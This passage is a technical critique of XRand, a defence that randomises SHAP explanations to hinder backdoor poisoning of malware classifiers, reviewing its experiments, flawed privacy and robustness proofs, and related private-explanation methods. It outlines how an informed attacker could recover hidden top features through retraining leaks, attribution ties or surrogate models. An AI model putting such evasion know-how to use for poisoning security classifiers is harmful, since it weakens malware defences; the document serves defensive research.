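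The exchanges are random, so some draws protect the model better than others. At a total budget of 10, about 40% of draws leave at least one of LightGBM's top ten features in place. The paper gives each success rate as a single number, without the spread across draws or the number of draws.

### Longer triggers

Nguyen and colleagues also varied the trigger size, trying 5, 10 and 15 features against LightGBM at 0.25% poisoning, and 16, 32 and 64 against EmberNN at 1%. Larger triggers worked better against both models, but attack success stayed low at every size for privacy budgets from 0.1 to 10.

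This comparison varies both the attack and the defence. Because $k$ equals the trigger size, a larger trigger leaves less of the total privacy budget for each feature, so XRand randomises each feature more heavily against the stronger attack.

A real service might guess the trigger size wrongly. Suppose it sets $k$ to 10 and the attacker uses the 32 features that appear to rank highest. At a budget of 1, XRand moves nearly all of the true top ten to places between 11th and 60th. If each of those places is equally likely, about 44% of the moved features land between 11th and 32nd, so the attacker's trigger would still contain four or five of the true top ten. Nguyen and colleagues did not test this mismatch or an attacker who adapts to XRand in any other way.

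### Missing comparisons

The paper and its appendices report no tests of random triggers, triggers from a surrogate model, the 2021 strategies based on absolute values, or a service that returns no explanations. Results from each of these tests would change how to interpret the 10.2%.

Testing random triggers would show how much the altered explanations still help the attacker. If ten randomly chosen features got about 10% of malware past LightGBM, XRand would have removed the attacker's whole advantage. If they got only 1% past, the altered explanations would still be useful, since they narrow 2,351 features down to 60 fairly good ones. Random features with rare values might do better than 10%. The combined strategy picks common values, which teach the model little, so applying it to lower-ranked features may produce an unusually weak trigger.

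The absolute-value strategies were stronger against LightGBM. With 8 features and 1% poisoning, the best of them succeeded 97% of the time in 2021, compared with 76% for the combined strategy. The absolute-value strategies also use a different ranking from the one XRand hides. XRand changes attributions only near the goodware end of the signed ranking, so an important feature whose effects cancel out in the signed total would usually fall outside the swap window and keep its true attributions. An attacker who adds up absolute values could then still see how important it is. How much this helps the attacker depends on how far the two rankings overlap in EMBER, which nobody has reported.

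XRand's experiments include no surrogate attacker or other baseline, so they cannot show what Oksuz and colleagues call marginal leakage. The table shows why this matters for LightGBM, assuming that the attacker can tell which method works better and uses it.

| Success without the service's explanations | Best attack with SHAP explanations | Best attack with XRand, ε = 1 | Reduction from XRand |
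|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77.8% | 10.2% | 67.6 points |
| 40% | 77.8% | 40% | 37.8 points |
| 70% | 77.8% | 70% | 7.8 points |
| 82.3% | 82.3% | 82.3% | 0 |

The first three values in the left-hand column are hypothetical. The last comes from Severi and colleagues' attack on LightGBM with an EmberNN surrogate, though that attack used 16 trigger features and the company's full training data. XRand would make no difference against an attacker with those resources.

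An attacker who knows about XRand can ignore its explanations and do as well as if there were none. XRand therefore cannot protect the model better than withholding explanations would, unless it misleads attackers who trust it. Against attackers it doesn't mislead, its only possible advantage over withholding explanations is that the ones it provides are still useful.

### Squared error

Nguyen and colleagues' first measure of lost usefulness is the squared difference between the original and altered attributions, summed over all features and files. This sum falls as the budget rises, and at a given budget it is lower when the swap window is smaller.

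These trends help an owner choose settings, but the total is hard to interpret on its own because it grows with the number of files and depends on the scale of the model's output. Dividing it by the sum of the squared original attributions would make it easier to interpret. In the earlier five-feature example, XRand's squared error of 0.08 is about 5% of the original sum of squares, 1.65. But those small changes left B, C and D with identical scores, so a user could no longer tell which of the three mattered most.

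### The log-odds test

The main test of faithfulness is whether the model relies on the features that an explanation ranks as most important. For each file, Nguyen and colleagues erase the 20% of features ranked highest and measure the change in the log-odds of the prediction. If erasing them lowers the probability of malware from 98% to 50%, for instance, the log-odds change by about 4. A larger change means that the explanation is more faithful.

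They ran the test on 20,000 harmless and malicious files, using ordinary SHAP explanations and XRand's explanations at privacy budgets of 1, 10 and 20. They present the scores as box plots and conclude that XRand's explanations at budgets of 1 and 10 are comparable to SHAP's. They attribute this to the small value of $k$, for example 10, which means XRand randomises only a small set of goodware-oriented features and still captures the important ones.

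They support this with plots of one file's attributions before and after XRand, which show only minor differences, in fewer than 10 of the 2,351 features. The appendix has similar plots for three more files. Neither the text nor the captions give the privacy budget, which matters because a large budget would leave almost any explanation unchanged.

The picture shows that XRand preserves most of the explanation. But the explanation can still be misleading, even with more than 99% of its attributions correct, if the few features that differ are the ones a user would read first.

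### Why erasing 20% of the features hides the exchanges

The log-odds test has a similar problem. It erases the top 20 per cent of a file's features, which is 470 of 2,351, whereas XRand with $k=10$ and $\tau=50$ exchanges features only within the top 60 of the aggregated ranking. If two exchanged features are both in a file's top 470 before and after the exchange, the test erases the same features with or without the exchange, so the score does not change. Nguyen and colleagues do not discuss this, but it follows from their settings.

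Suppose erasing a feature lowers the log-odds by exactly its attribution. In one file, the top 10 features contribute 0.3 each, the next 50 contribute 0.1 each and the next 410 contribute 0.01 each. In this example, XRand swaps all of the top 10 with randomly chosen features from the next 50. The table shows the average change in log-odds after erasing the features that each explanation ranks highest.

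| Features erased | SHAP ranking | XRand ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| 60 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 470 | 12.1 | 12.1 |

The top ten features in XRand's explanation have only a third of the effect of the real top ten, yet both explanations get the same score on the test with 470 features. An explanation that listed those 470 features in reverse order would also get that score.

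In a real file, a feature in the top 60 overall can have a tiny attribution, so an exchange can move it into or out of that file's top 470. But ten exchanges affect at most 41 attributions, so at most 41 of the 470 erased features, or about 9%, can differ. Similar scores at budgets of 1, 10 and 20 are therefore to be expected whether or not the exchanges disrupt the top of the list.

The 20% figure comes from image recognition. In *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) erased up to 157 pixels, or 20% of each image, to turn one handwritten digit into another, such as an 8 into a 3. Removing a pen stroke means erasing many pixels, and users don't need to know which pixel ranked first. In a malware report, though, each feature is a separate reason that an analyst might check.

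Shrikumar and colleagues also erased only pixels that favoured the original digit over the target. If Nguyen and colleagues did the same, the test on files classified as malware would mostly erase malware-oriented features, while XRand mostly exchanges goodware-oriented ones. The exchanges would have even less effect on the scores for those files. Nguyen and colleagues do not say whether they ranked features by signed or absolute attributions.

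The same 20% test would have been much more demanding on the PDF data. The PDF files have 135 features, so the test would erase 27, while XRand was hiding the top 30. Nguyen and colleagues report no faithfulness results for PDFs. Their test used 20,000 samples and the PDF collection has only 10,000, so they must have run it on other data.

### Sharper tests

A better test would focus on the part of the explanation that people use. Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, compared six explanation methods on four security systems and assumed that an expert would typically inspect the top ten features. They proposed erasing the most relevant features and recording how quickly the model's score for its original verdict falls. For a neural network that classified PDFs, erasing 25 features chosen by any of the three best methods was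 enough to bring the score all the way down. They also measured the share of top features that two explanations have in common.

For XRand, the first measure would mean erasing 1, 5, 10 and 20 features instead of 470. The second would give a very low result on the aggregated ranking, because at a budget of 10 the number of top-ten features XRand keeps averages about 0.5. Results for individual files would probably be higher, because a file's most important features usually include some that XRand does not change.

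Such a test should report results for "malicious" and "harmless" verdicts separately. A customer whose program the classifier blocked wants to know what made it look malicious, and XRand leaves most of those reasons intact. An analyst who asks why a piece of malware passed as harmless needs the goodware-oriented features, which XRand hides. Nguyen and colleagues' conclusion may well hold for the customer but not the analyst.

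For EMBER, erasing fixed numbers of features would work better than erasing percentages of them. Some language researchers average over several cut-offs. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022), for example, uses the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. On EMBER, 1% is 24 features and 5% is 118, so exchanges within the top 60 would not change which features are erased at the four larger cut-offs.

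Another measure, sufficiency, tests whether the model makes the same prediction when only the top features are kept. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) uses it alongside log-odds for text models. With ten features kept, it would show whether the top features in XRand's explanations are enough to support the prediction.

Every erasure test must replace the features it removes. Setting hundreds of them to zero can produce an input that no real program could have, and the model's output for that input may reveal little about its behaviour on real files. *Smaller is Better* (2025), a study of AI in vehicles, removes the most important features five at a time and replaces them with noisy estimates to keep the inputs realistic.

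Related features cause another difficulty. *A Comparative Analysis of DNN-based White-Box Explainable AI Methods in Network Security* (2025) found a case in which a model's accuracy stayed the same or rose after the top features were removed, possibly because the remaining features carried the same information. This overlap could also explain a small gap between SHAP and XRand, so a test should also include a random ranking to show how low the score can go.

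Stability, meaning how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly, is a poor substitute for these tests. *DeepLeak* (2026), which alters explanations to hide whether a record was in the training data, measures their usefulness this way. But XRand applies the same stored exchanges to every file, so similar files could get similar explanations that are wrong in the same way.

The most direct test of whether XRand's explanations remain useful for debugging would be to have analysts use them to find a fault in a classifier. Warnecke and colleagues used explanations to find features that had nothing to do with security but strongly influenced all four systems. An experimenter could train a malware classifier to rely on one such feature as a sign of harmlessness, then give some analysts SHAP explanations, some XRand explanations and some only the predictions. If the analysts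 with XRand explanations found the fault about as often as those with SHAP explanations, XRand's explanations would have kept their value for debugging. If they did no better than the analysts with only predictions, the company could withhold explanations without making debugging harder.

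## What XRand's guarantees cover and what they leave open

Nguyen and colleagues tested one attacker, but they make formal claims that would apply to any attacker. Theorem 1 limits how much XRand's exchanges reveal about the feature ranking. Two robustness certificates give the number of poisoned files, or the size of trigger, that the classifier can withstand. Such guarantees would be worth more than experiments because, as Jia, Cao and Gong (2020) point out in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, adaptive attackers often break defences that rest on experiments alone. But Theorem 1 holds for far fewer pairs of explanations than its wording suggests, and neither certificate follows from the results it builds on.

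### The proof of Theorem 1

In Theorem 1, the two private inputs are aggregated explanations, $w$ and $\tilde w$, and the output is the feature $z$ that XRand puts in place $i$. Nguyen and colleagues bound the ratio in one line:

$$\frac{\Pr[z\mid w]}{\Pr[z\mid\tilde w]}\;\le\;\frac{p_i}{\min_j q_{ij}}=\frac{e^{\beta}}{(\tau-1)\min_j s_{ij}}\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon_i}.$$

This works if $\tilde w$ can produce every output that $w$ can, and if $\beta$ and the exchange shares are the same for both. The proof assumes this by using one $\beta$, one window and one set of shares for both. But the service calculates all three from the private explanation, so they can differ between $w$ and $\tilde w$.

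A small example, not taken from the paper, shows the problem. Suppose XRand protects the top two features with a window of three, all exchanges are penalised equally, and each top feature has a budget of 1. The table gives the chance that each feature appears in first place under four possible true rankings.

| Feature shown first | True ranking ABCDEF | CBADEF | BACDEF | ABCDFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
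| A | 47.5% | 17.5% | 0 | 47.5% |
| B | 0 | 0 | 47.5% | 0 |
| C | 17.5% | 47.5% | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| D | 17.5% | 17.5% | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| E | 17.5% | 17.5% | 17.5% | 0 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17.5% |

The first two rankings satisfy the bound, since 47.5% is $e$ times 17.5%. The third does not, because XRand exchanges top features only with window features and so can never show A first when A ranks second. In the fourth ranking, E and F have swapped places at the edge of the window, so anyone who sees E in first place can rule that ranking out.

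The same thing happens at the edge of a realistic window. With ten top features, a window of 50 and a budget of 1 per feature, there is about a 17% chance that at least one top feature draws the feature ranked 60th, and no chance that any draws the one ranked 61st. If those two features have nearly equal totals, a tiny change in the model can swap their ranks, and the guarantee then no longer covers the pair of explanations.

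Even the first two rankings fail once second place also counts. XRand can move C into second place if the true ranking is ABCDEF, but not if it is CBADEF, because C is then a top feature itself. In general, when XRand protects two or more features, the ratio for the whole list is finite only if both explanations have the same feature in each top place and the same set of features in the window. The theorem therefore does not protect the identity of the top features, which the attacker wants to know.

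### A more generous reading

Treating the output as the unordered set of features shown in the top ten makes the ratio finite for any two explanations with the same 60 candidates, provided that each exchanged feature gets a different partner. With equal costs, the claimed total then holds at a budget of 10 but not at 1. At 1, some sets are about nine times as likely under one true top ten as under another that differs in a single member, whereas the budget allows a factor of 2.7. XRand moves almost every top feature at this budget, so a feature's appearance in the displayed top ten is evidence that it is not in the true top ten.

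Unequal penalties for exchanging features cause a separate problem. Suppose the privacy budget is 1 and the window is 50. If feature A ranks first in one model and every exchange has the same penalty, XRand shows A first 5.2% of the time. If A is in the window of another model, and exchanging it with the top feature has a penalty 3 higher than any other exchange, XRand shows A first only 0.1% of the time. The ratio of these probabilities is about 51, which corresponds to a budget of 3.9 rather than 1.

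A service could repair this part of XRand by fixing the candidates, the exchange probabilities and $\beta$ without using the private model. But the theorem would still cover only the choice of exchanges, whereas users receive altered attributions that the service computes from each file's true SHAP values. The post-processing rule does not cover this second use of private data. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018) state the same limit for their own method in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*.

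### The training-time certificate

The certificate against poisoned training data builds on bagging, in which a company trains many base models on small random samples of its data and takes a majority vote. If few files are poisoned, most samples contain none of them. Jia and colleagues prove that the vote on a given test file stays the same as long as the number of poisoned files does not exceed a certified poisoning size. For an attacker who only adds files, this is

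$$r^*=\Bigl\lceil n\bigl(\sqrt[b]{1+g}-1\bigr)-1\Bigr\rceil,$$

where $n$ is the number of training files and $b$ the number in each sample. The gap $g$ is the difference between a lower bound on the winning label's probability and an upper bound on the runner-up's, less small rounding terms. On 60,000 handwritten digits, with 1,000 base models and samples of 100, 91.1% of test images were classified correctly with a guarantee against 100 poisoned training examples.

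Nguyen and colleagues calculate this size for the company's own trusted data, $D$, and again after adding the files that outsiders supplied, which gives $D'$. They subtract:

$$r=r^*_{D}-r^*_{D'}.$$

They present $r$ as the number of poisoned files in the outsiders' data that the classifier can withstand. The following figures, calculated with Jia and colleagues' formula from invented data with $b=100$, show that the subtraction does not measure this.

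| Training data | Files | Gap | Certified size | XRand's $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted files only | 100,000 | 0.8 | 589 | – |
| With 100,000 clean outside files | 200,000 | 0.8 | 1,179 | −590 |
| With outside files whose poison cuts the gap | 200,000 | 0.1 | 190 | 399 |

Clean data produce a negative result, and the certificate appears to improve as the poison does more damage. The paper's own explanation also treats a large difference as a sign that the outside data are heavily poisoned. One number cannot measure both safety and contamination, and Jia and colleagues' theorem supports neither use. The theorem would give the number of files that could be poisoned without having affected the verdict if it were applied to the combined data without subtraction.

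The borrowed results also contain what look like misprints. Jia and colleagues prove that the vote's label stays the same up to $r^*$, but in the XRand paper's version it changes. The printed formula for $r^*$ also omits the −1 inside the brackets, which adds the size of the whole training set to the result. Jia and colleagues prove their bound tight by showing that some learning algorithm fails just beyond it. Nguyen and colleagues argue only that one more poisoned file would raise $r^*_{D'}$ by one, but poison that narrows the gap would usually lower it.

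Neither ε nor the explanations appear in any of these formulas. The link to XRand comes from an experiment in which Nguyen and colleagues trained on 6,000 files poisoned with triggers built from XRand's explanations. Certified accuracy, the share of test files both correctly classified and certified, was higher at smaller privacy budgets. This is further evidence that those triggers were weak, but it doesn't limit an attacker who builds triggers some other way.

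Bagging's guarantee also applies to a fixed test file, whereas a backdoor attacker changes that file too. *BagFlip*, a 2022 paper on certified defences by Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, therefore defines robustness to a backdoor more strictly, requiring the verdict to stay the same when the attacker alters both the training set and the test input within stated limits. Bagging can show that poison did not decide the verdict on a file that carries a trigger, but not that the same malware would have received the same verdict without the trigger.

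### The prediction-time certificate

The other certificate is a bound on how large a trigger can be before it changes a prediction. It adapts PixelDP, which Lecuyer and colleagues introduced for images. PixelDP treats the features of one input as records in a private database. It adds random noise to the input or to an early layer of the network, runs the model many times and averages the scores. A small change to the input can then move the average score only slightly.

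With two classes and Laplace noise, PixelDP certifies a prediction if the winning class's average score exceeds $e^{2\varepsilon}$ times the other's. The winner needs about 55% when ε is 0.1 and 88% when ε is 1, with some allowance for error in the average. The noise must have standard deviation

$$\sigma=\frac{\sqrt{2}\,\Delta L}{\varepsilon},$$

where $L$ is the size of the attack. The sensitivity $\Delta$ is the largest change that a one-unit change in the input can cause in whatever the noise is added to. If the noise goes straight into the input, $\Delta$ is exactly 1.

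Nguyen and colleagues replace this maximum with an average, the mean absolute change that XRand makes to an attribution:

$$\Delta_{\alpha|w}=\frac{1}{|X|\,d}\sum_{x\in X}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\bigl|w_{x,i}-w'_{x,i}\bigr|.$$

Here $X$ is a set of files and $d$ is the number of features. The paper acknowledges that a direct mapping from explanations to input noise is hard to find, and offers this average as a workaround. But an average does not limit the worst case, and this one measures changes in explanations rather than in the input or the model's output.

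The error can be large. If XRand changed 41 of EMBER's 2,351 attributions by 0.1 each, the average would be about 0.0017. Using that figure in place of 1 would make the certified trigger about 570 times too large for a given amount of noise. If XRand changed nothing, the average would be zero, and the formula would certify the classifier against triggers of any size with no noise.

Nguyen and colleagues argue that some input noise must give the same privacy guarantee as the randomised explanations. Even if such noise exists, it cannot protect a classifier that does not add it to its inputs, and XRand as described does not change the classifier's predictions. For a PixelDP certificate, the service would have to add the noise to every file and average many predictions, which would reduce accuracy to some extent.

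For budgets from 0.1 to 1, the paper reports certified accuracies of 89.17% and 90.42%, but does not specify which settings each belongs to or how large a trigger they cover. The size matters because certified accuracy against an attack of size zero is just ordinary accuracy, as Lecuyer and colleagues note. They do give a size for their own method, PixelDP, which certified 60% accuracy on ImageNet, a large image collection, against changes of up to 0.1 in Euclidean distance, and reduced ordinary accuracy by 8.5 points.

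Distance is also an awkward measure for malware. Setting the operating-system version to 38,078, as one of the 2021 triggers does, counts as an enormous change unless the company rescales the feature first. Nguyen and colleagues got a certified accuracy of 50% with another technique, boosted randomised smoothing. A classifier that gives every file the same verdict would also score 50% on EMBER's test set, which is half malware.

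### Limiting the influence of poisoned files directly

Differential privacy can limit poisoning more directly if the company applies it to training. In DP-SGD, the usual method, the company caps each training example's effect on each model update and adds noise to the update. The private input is now a training record, so the guarantee limits how much one file can change the finished model, regardless of how the attacker chose the trigger.

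Razmi, Lou and Xiong (2023), in *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?*, describe a bound due to Ma and colleagues. Let $J$ be the attacker's average loss, a positive number that falls as the attacker gets closer to the goal. With $r$ poisoned examples,

$$J(\text{poisoned data})\;\ge\;e^{-r\varepsilon}\,J(\text{clean data}).$$

At a training budget of 1, one poisoned file cannot cut the loss below 37% of its original value, but ten could cut it to 0.005%, so the bound barely limits an attack with ten. Keeping the loss at or above 37% with 6,000 poisoned files (1% of EMBER's labelled training data) would take a budget of 1/6,000. Razmi and colleagues call the bound loose, so a real attack may reduce the loss by much less than it allows.

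They tested four private training methods on images. In their attack, the attacker adds a small patch to some images from one class and relabels them as another class. With half the class poisoned, the attack succeeded 98.1% of the time on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, against a model with 91.24% ordinary accuracy. The table shows the accuracy each method achieved while holding the attack's success rate to 1% or less, with 10% of the class poisoned.

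| Method | How it works | Accuracy | Training budget ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD | Caps and randomises each example's effect | 88.67% | 2 |
| PATE | Trains a model on votes from models with separate data | 85.02% | Unlimited (no noise) |
| ALIBI | Randomises labels, then corrects for the noise | 89.53% | 2 |
| LP-2ST | Randomises labels in two stages | 79.9% | 0.9 |

PATE resisted the attack best when it added no noise, which meant it gave no privacy guarantee. Most of its resistance came from splitting the data and ignoring uncertain votes. DP-SGD's results depended heavily on the optimiser and on how tightly it limited each example's influence. Razmi and colleagues think this explains why earlier studies disagreed about whether DP-SGD helps. The two methods that protect only labels may do less against malware backdoors, because clean-label poisoning leaves every label correct.

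Some certificates now cover changes to both the training data and the test input. *BagFlip* combines bagging with random changes to features in the training and test data. It counts how many features the attacker alters, which suits malware better than a distance measure does. In *PECAN*, Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2023) train networks on separate parts of the data and certify each network's prediction against changes to the test input. They evaluated both methods on malware and image data.

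*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) gives a general way to combine a guarantee for training with one for prediction. For each randomised step, it uses a full curve of privacy guarantees, instead of a single ε, to track how much the step can reveal, then combines the curves numerically. Its calculation covers noise that the system actually adds at both stages, which provides the connection between them that XRand's certificates lack. The framework also corrects earlier work that understated the effect of several poisoned examples at once. Its experiments used only MNIST digits and CIFAR-10, and the method requires training many models and loses some accuracy.

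All of these certificates are hard to apply at the poisoning levels used in the malware experiments. By Jia and colleagues' formula, a bagged classifier can withstand 1% added poison only if each base model trains on at most 69 files, even when the vote is unanimous. If the data is split into separate partitions, 6,000 poisoned files could affect 6,000 models, so the company would need more than 12,000 models, each trained on about 50 of EMBER's files. Certificates are more realistic against attackers who can add only a few dozen files.

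A company can also try to repair a finished model. *PBP* (2024) fine-tunes malware classifiers on a held-back 10% of the training data to remove backdoors, and tests this on triggers from the 2021 combined strategy.

### An attacker who knows about XRand

An attacker who knows how XRand works could do better in several ways than the one in Nguyen and colleagues' experiments. None of these ways has been tested experimentally, and the estimates below assume ten top features, a window of 50 and equal exchange costs.

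Sending the same file repeatedly does not help an attacker, because the service draws its exchanges once and stores them. But when the company retrains its model and draws again, it uses more of its privacy budget and exposes the exchanges. If the true ranking stays the same, a window feature either keeps its place or moves into the top ten. A true top-ten feature usually moves to a random place between 11th and 60th, which usually changes with each draw. Any feature shown at two different places below tenth must therefore be a true top-ten feature.

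| Total budget for each version | True top features exposed by two versions, on average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9.4 of 10 |
| 10 | 8.8 of 10 |
| 20 | 7.4 of 10 |
| 50 | 0.6 of 10 |

XRand exposes more at smaller budgets because it moves more features, while at a budget of 50 most top features stay on display. If XRand met its stated guarantee, two versions with a budget of 1 each could raise the attacker's confidence that a given candidate is in the top ten from 17% to at most 60%. In practice, retraining also shifts the true ranking, and tied attributions make the displayed ranking less precise. But an exchanged top feature moves by 17 places on average between versions, which would often stand out from the usual shifts. The company could avoid this leak by keeping its old exchanges, at the risk that they no longer hide the new top features.

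An attacker may be able to identify the exchanges from ties, without any retraining. XRand often gives exchanged features exactly equal attributions, as it did with B, C and D in the earlier five-feature example. Exact ties between non-zero SHAP values are probably rare otherwise. If the same features tie across many files, the attacker can guess which pair XRand exchanged. Since every exchange moves a top feature down and a window feature up, the attacker then knows which of the two belongs at the top.

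The attacker can also check the explanations against the predictions, which XRand does not alter. The attacker can still identify the 60 candidates from the altered ranking, and running KernelSHAP on those alone takes at least 59 model evaluations per file, or 47,200 for 800 files instead of about 1.9 million. Nguyen and colleagues' service returns only a label, but the sum of a file's attributions gives a fair estimate of the score up to a constant. If the service does return scores, the attacker can tell that XRand has altered a file's explanation when the attributions don't add up to the score minus the baseline.

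Finally, the attacker can avoid the shuffled ranking by choosing features just below the window, whose attributions XRand does not alter. Ranking features by absolute value or training a surrogate model also avoids it.

### Raising the attacker's cost

Defenders can reply that a security measure doesn't have to stop everyone. Many attackers will not read the paper, and XRand works very well against those who trust the altered ranking. Others will need more time and queries, which gives the company more chances to notice them. With a limit of 100 requests a day, collecting 800 explanations takes 8 days, and 47,200 evaluations take 472 days. An attacker could open more accounts, but that costs money and attracts attention.

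This is a good argument for using XRand where a company has already decided to publish explanations. How much harder XRand makes an attack is still an open question, though, because an attacker who can identify the exchanges from ties needs hardly any extra queries. Some evidence from model copying suggests that altering explanations can have little effect. Oksuz and colleagues cite an attack in which simple perturbation of the explanations changed the copy's accuracy by at most 0.65 percentage points, but XRand's changes are more targeted. An experiment could measure the added difficulty by comparing an informed attacker's success with and without XRand at increasing query limits.

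## Other ways of randomising explanations and their cost in faithfulness

XRand is one of several methods that randomise explanations. Most of the others protect people in the training data or people whose records are being explained, and none of the studies below tests a backdoor attack. The studies still help in judging XRand because each measures, in some way, how much faithfulness is lost when noise is added. That loss depends on where the noise is added and on whether the attacker wants the same information as the honest user.

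### Three other leaks

In a membership inference attack, the attacker tries to find out whether a model's training data included a particular record, such as one patient's file. Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, showed that gradient-based explanations can reveal this. A model is usually more confident about examples it has trained on, so small changes to them barely affect its output, and their gradients are small. An attacker who sees an explanation with unusually low variance can guess that the record was in the training set.

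Explanations also make a model easier to copy. In *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (2018), Milli, Schmidt and colleagues studied a service that returns the gradient for each query. In a neural network with one hidden layer, whose units are either on or off for a given input, the gradient is the sum of the contributions of the units that are on. If an attacker finds two nearby inputs between which a single unit switches, the difference between the two gradients is that unit's contribution for every input feature at once.

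Copying a network with $h$ hidden units this way takes on the order of $h\log h$ queries, regardless of the number of features. According to Oksuz and colleagues, copying it from labels alone takes at least on the order of $dh$ queries, where $d$ is the number of features. For 100 hidden units and EMBER's 2,351 features, ignoring constant factors, the first method takes about 460 queries and the second at least 235,000.

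An explanation can reveal the input it describes. In *Feature Inference Attack on Shapley Values* (2024), the attacker has a victim's explanation, perhaps from a leaked report, and wants the victim's data. The attacker sends random inputs to the service and records the Shapley values it returns. For each feature, the attacker selects the random inputs whose Shapley value is close to the victim's. If those inputs have similar values for the feature, the victim's value is probably similar too. If they vary widely, the attacker skips that feature. Oksuz and colleagues report that the attack worked on services from Google, Microsoft and IBM, and that it recovered important features most reliably.

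### Noise in the training data or the model

If a company trains its model under differential privacy, ordinary explanations of that model can keep the privacy guarantee for training records and still be perfectly faithful to the model. However, the model may be less accurate than one trained without differential privacy, or may rely on different features.

*Explaining the Model, Protecting Your Data* found that private fine-tuning of image classifiers greatly weakened membership attacks based on explanations while keeping accuracy high.

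Ezzeddine, Zammar and colleagues (2026), in *Explanations Leak*, had less success with counterfactual explanations, which show a user a similar input that would have received a different prediction. One of their models used brainwave recordings to predict whether a person's eyes were open. The table shows the model's accuracy, and how often a membership attack was right with and without counterfactuals.

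| Training | Model accuracy | Attack accuracy, no counterfactuals | Attack accuracy, with counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96% | 58% | 77% |
| Private, ε = 10 | 90% | 57% | 68% |
| Private, ε = 5 | 88% | 38% | 74% |
| Private, ε = 3 | 87% | 27% | 79% |
| Private, ε = 1 | 82% | 26% | 43% |

At a budget of 3, the attack with counterfactuals did slightly better than against the ordinary model. One likely reason is that the explainer uses the training data, so the model's privacy guarantee does not cover the explainer's output. Attack accuracy is also a doubtful measure of protection, because an attacker who is right 26% of the time could reverse every guess and be right 74% of the time.

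Ezzeddine and colleagues also tried active learning, in which the company trains only on the records it expects to be most informative. Records left out of training have no membership to reveal. On the brainwave data, one combination of active learning and private training was about as accurate as private training on all the records, while using between 56% and 79% of them.

They judged counterfactuals by how far they were from the original input and how many features they changed. The average distance barely changed with the privacy budget, staying between 5.78 and 6.22 under private training alone. A short distance means that a counterfactual would be easy to act on, but it doesn't show whether the private model makes decisions on the same basis as the ordinary one.

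In *Optimizing Local Explanations in Private Tree Ensembles*, Allana, Fletcher and colleagues (2026) directly compared explanations from private and ordinary models. Their random forests choose the splits in each tree at random, without using the data, and use the privacy budget only for the class label at the end of each branch. An explanation is a list of conditions taken from a few well-performing trees, such as "bill below $434.50". They compared two lists using the Jaccard index, which is the number of features in both lists divided by the number in either.

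The index was between 0.39 and 0.87 for forests of 10 trees and between 0.88 and 1 for forests of 1,000. However, larger forests give longer lists, and long lists overlap heavily even when the forests have little else in common. If a dataset has 15 features and two lists each name 14 of them, the index is at least 13/15, or 0.87. Lowering ε from 1 to 0.001 did not change the index, which also suggests that it mostly reflects list length. The thresholds in the conditions did change, by 0.19 to 0.49 on average on a scale from 0 to 1. Membership attacks on the private forests did no better than guessing, but three of the four ordinary forests already resisted them.

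Noise can enter even earlier, in the training data. Dhaini, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2025), in *When Explainability Meets Privacy*, rewrote film reviews, news articles and customer reviews with three privacy-preserving methods, then trained five language models on the results. They tested explanations by removing the highest-ranked words to see how far the model's confidence fell, and by keeping only those words to see how much confidence remained. They combined these results and the model's F1 score into a single score from 0 to 1.

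With explanations given three quarters of the weight, news articles scored 0.713 without privacy and between 0.301 and 0.786 with it. The apparent improvement at the top of that range could be due to one or two models that trained badly on the original articles, since the score without privacy had a standard deviation of 0.20, compared with 0.03 for the best private result. Dhaini and colleagues did not test any attacks, so their scores measure only the loss caused by the noise.

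### Noise in the explanation

Adding noise to the explanation leaves the model's accuracy unchanged but makes the explanation less faithful to the model. *Model Explanations with Differential Privacy* (2020) treats an explanation as a small model that the service fits to data by gradient descent. Adding noise during fitting protects this data, which private training of the main model may not cover.

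Each new explanation uses more of the privacy budget. To use less, the main algorithm starts each fit from explanations it has already released, which give it a better starting point. Another version produces explanations without using any more of the budget. The paper proves how quickly the noisy fit improves. It also finds that protecting the main model can interfere with protecting the explanations, because a private model's decision boundary is more random, which makes the fit take longer and use more of the budget.

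*DeepLeak* reduces how much explanations reveal about which images were in the training set, but it offers no formal guarantee. For explanation methods without adjustable settings, it limits extreme attributions (clipping), sets weak ones to zero (masking) and adds random noise. For SHAP and other adjustable methods, it searches for settings that leak less. Across 15 methods and three image collections, it reports 46.5% to 95% less membership leakage, with an average utility loss of at most 3.3%. With SHAP explanations of traffic-sign images, the attacker identified 0.29% of training images at a 0.1% false-alarm rate, down from 28.83%.

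The 3.3% utility loss is a loss of stability, so it doesn't measure how faithful the explanations remained. The researchers considered a faithfulness measure but dropped it because its scale varied too much between methods. Stability got worse in only eight of the 45 combinations of method and dataset. The average loss across those eight was 3.3%, and the largest was 8.36%.

Stability improved in most of the other cases, partly because noise itself can raise the stability score. For one method on the traffic signs, adding noise alone made explanations 88% less sensitive to small changes in the image, which counts as a gain in stability, while masking alone made them 114% more sensitive.

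Allana, Dara and colleagues (2025), in *Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, compared different places to add protection against one attack, in which the attacker tries to infer someone's sex, race or age from their explanation. Synthetic training data weakened the attack in 48% of cases and private training in 44%; in the rest, the attack became more successful. Adding noise to the explanations cut the attack's success by up to 49.47%, often to near chance. These results make sense because the attack targets the user's own record, while private training protects only training records.

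The faithfulness scores mostly stayed close to their original values. Two of the three scores compare attributions with the change in the model's output when features are removed or reset. It is surprising that noise could hide a person's sex or race with so little effect on these scores. Scoring purely random explanations the same way would show whether the measures can detect this kind of damage.

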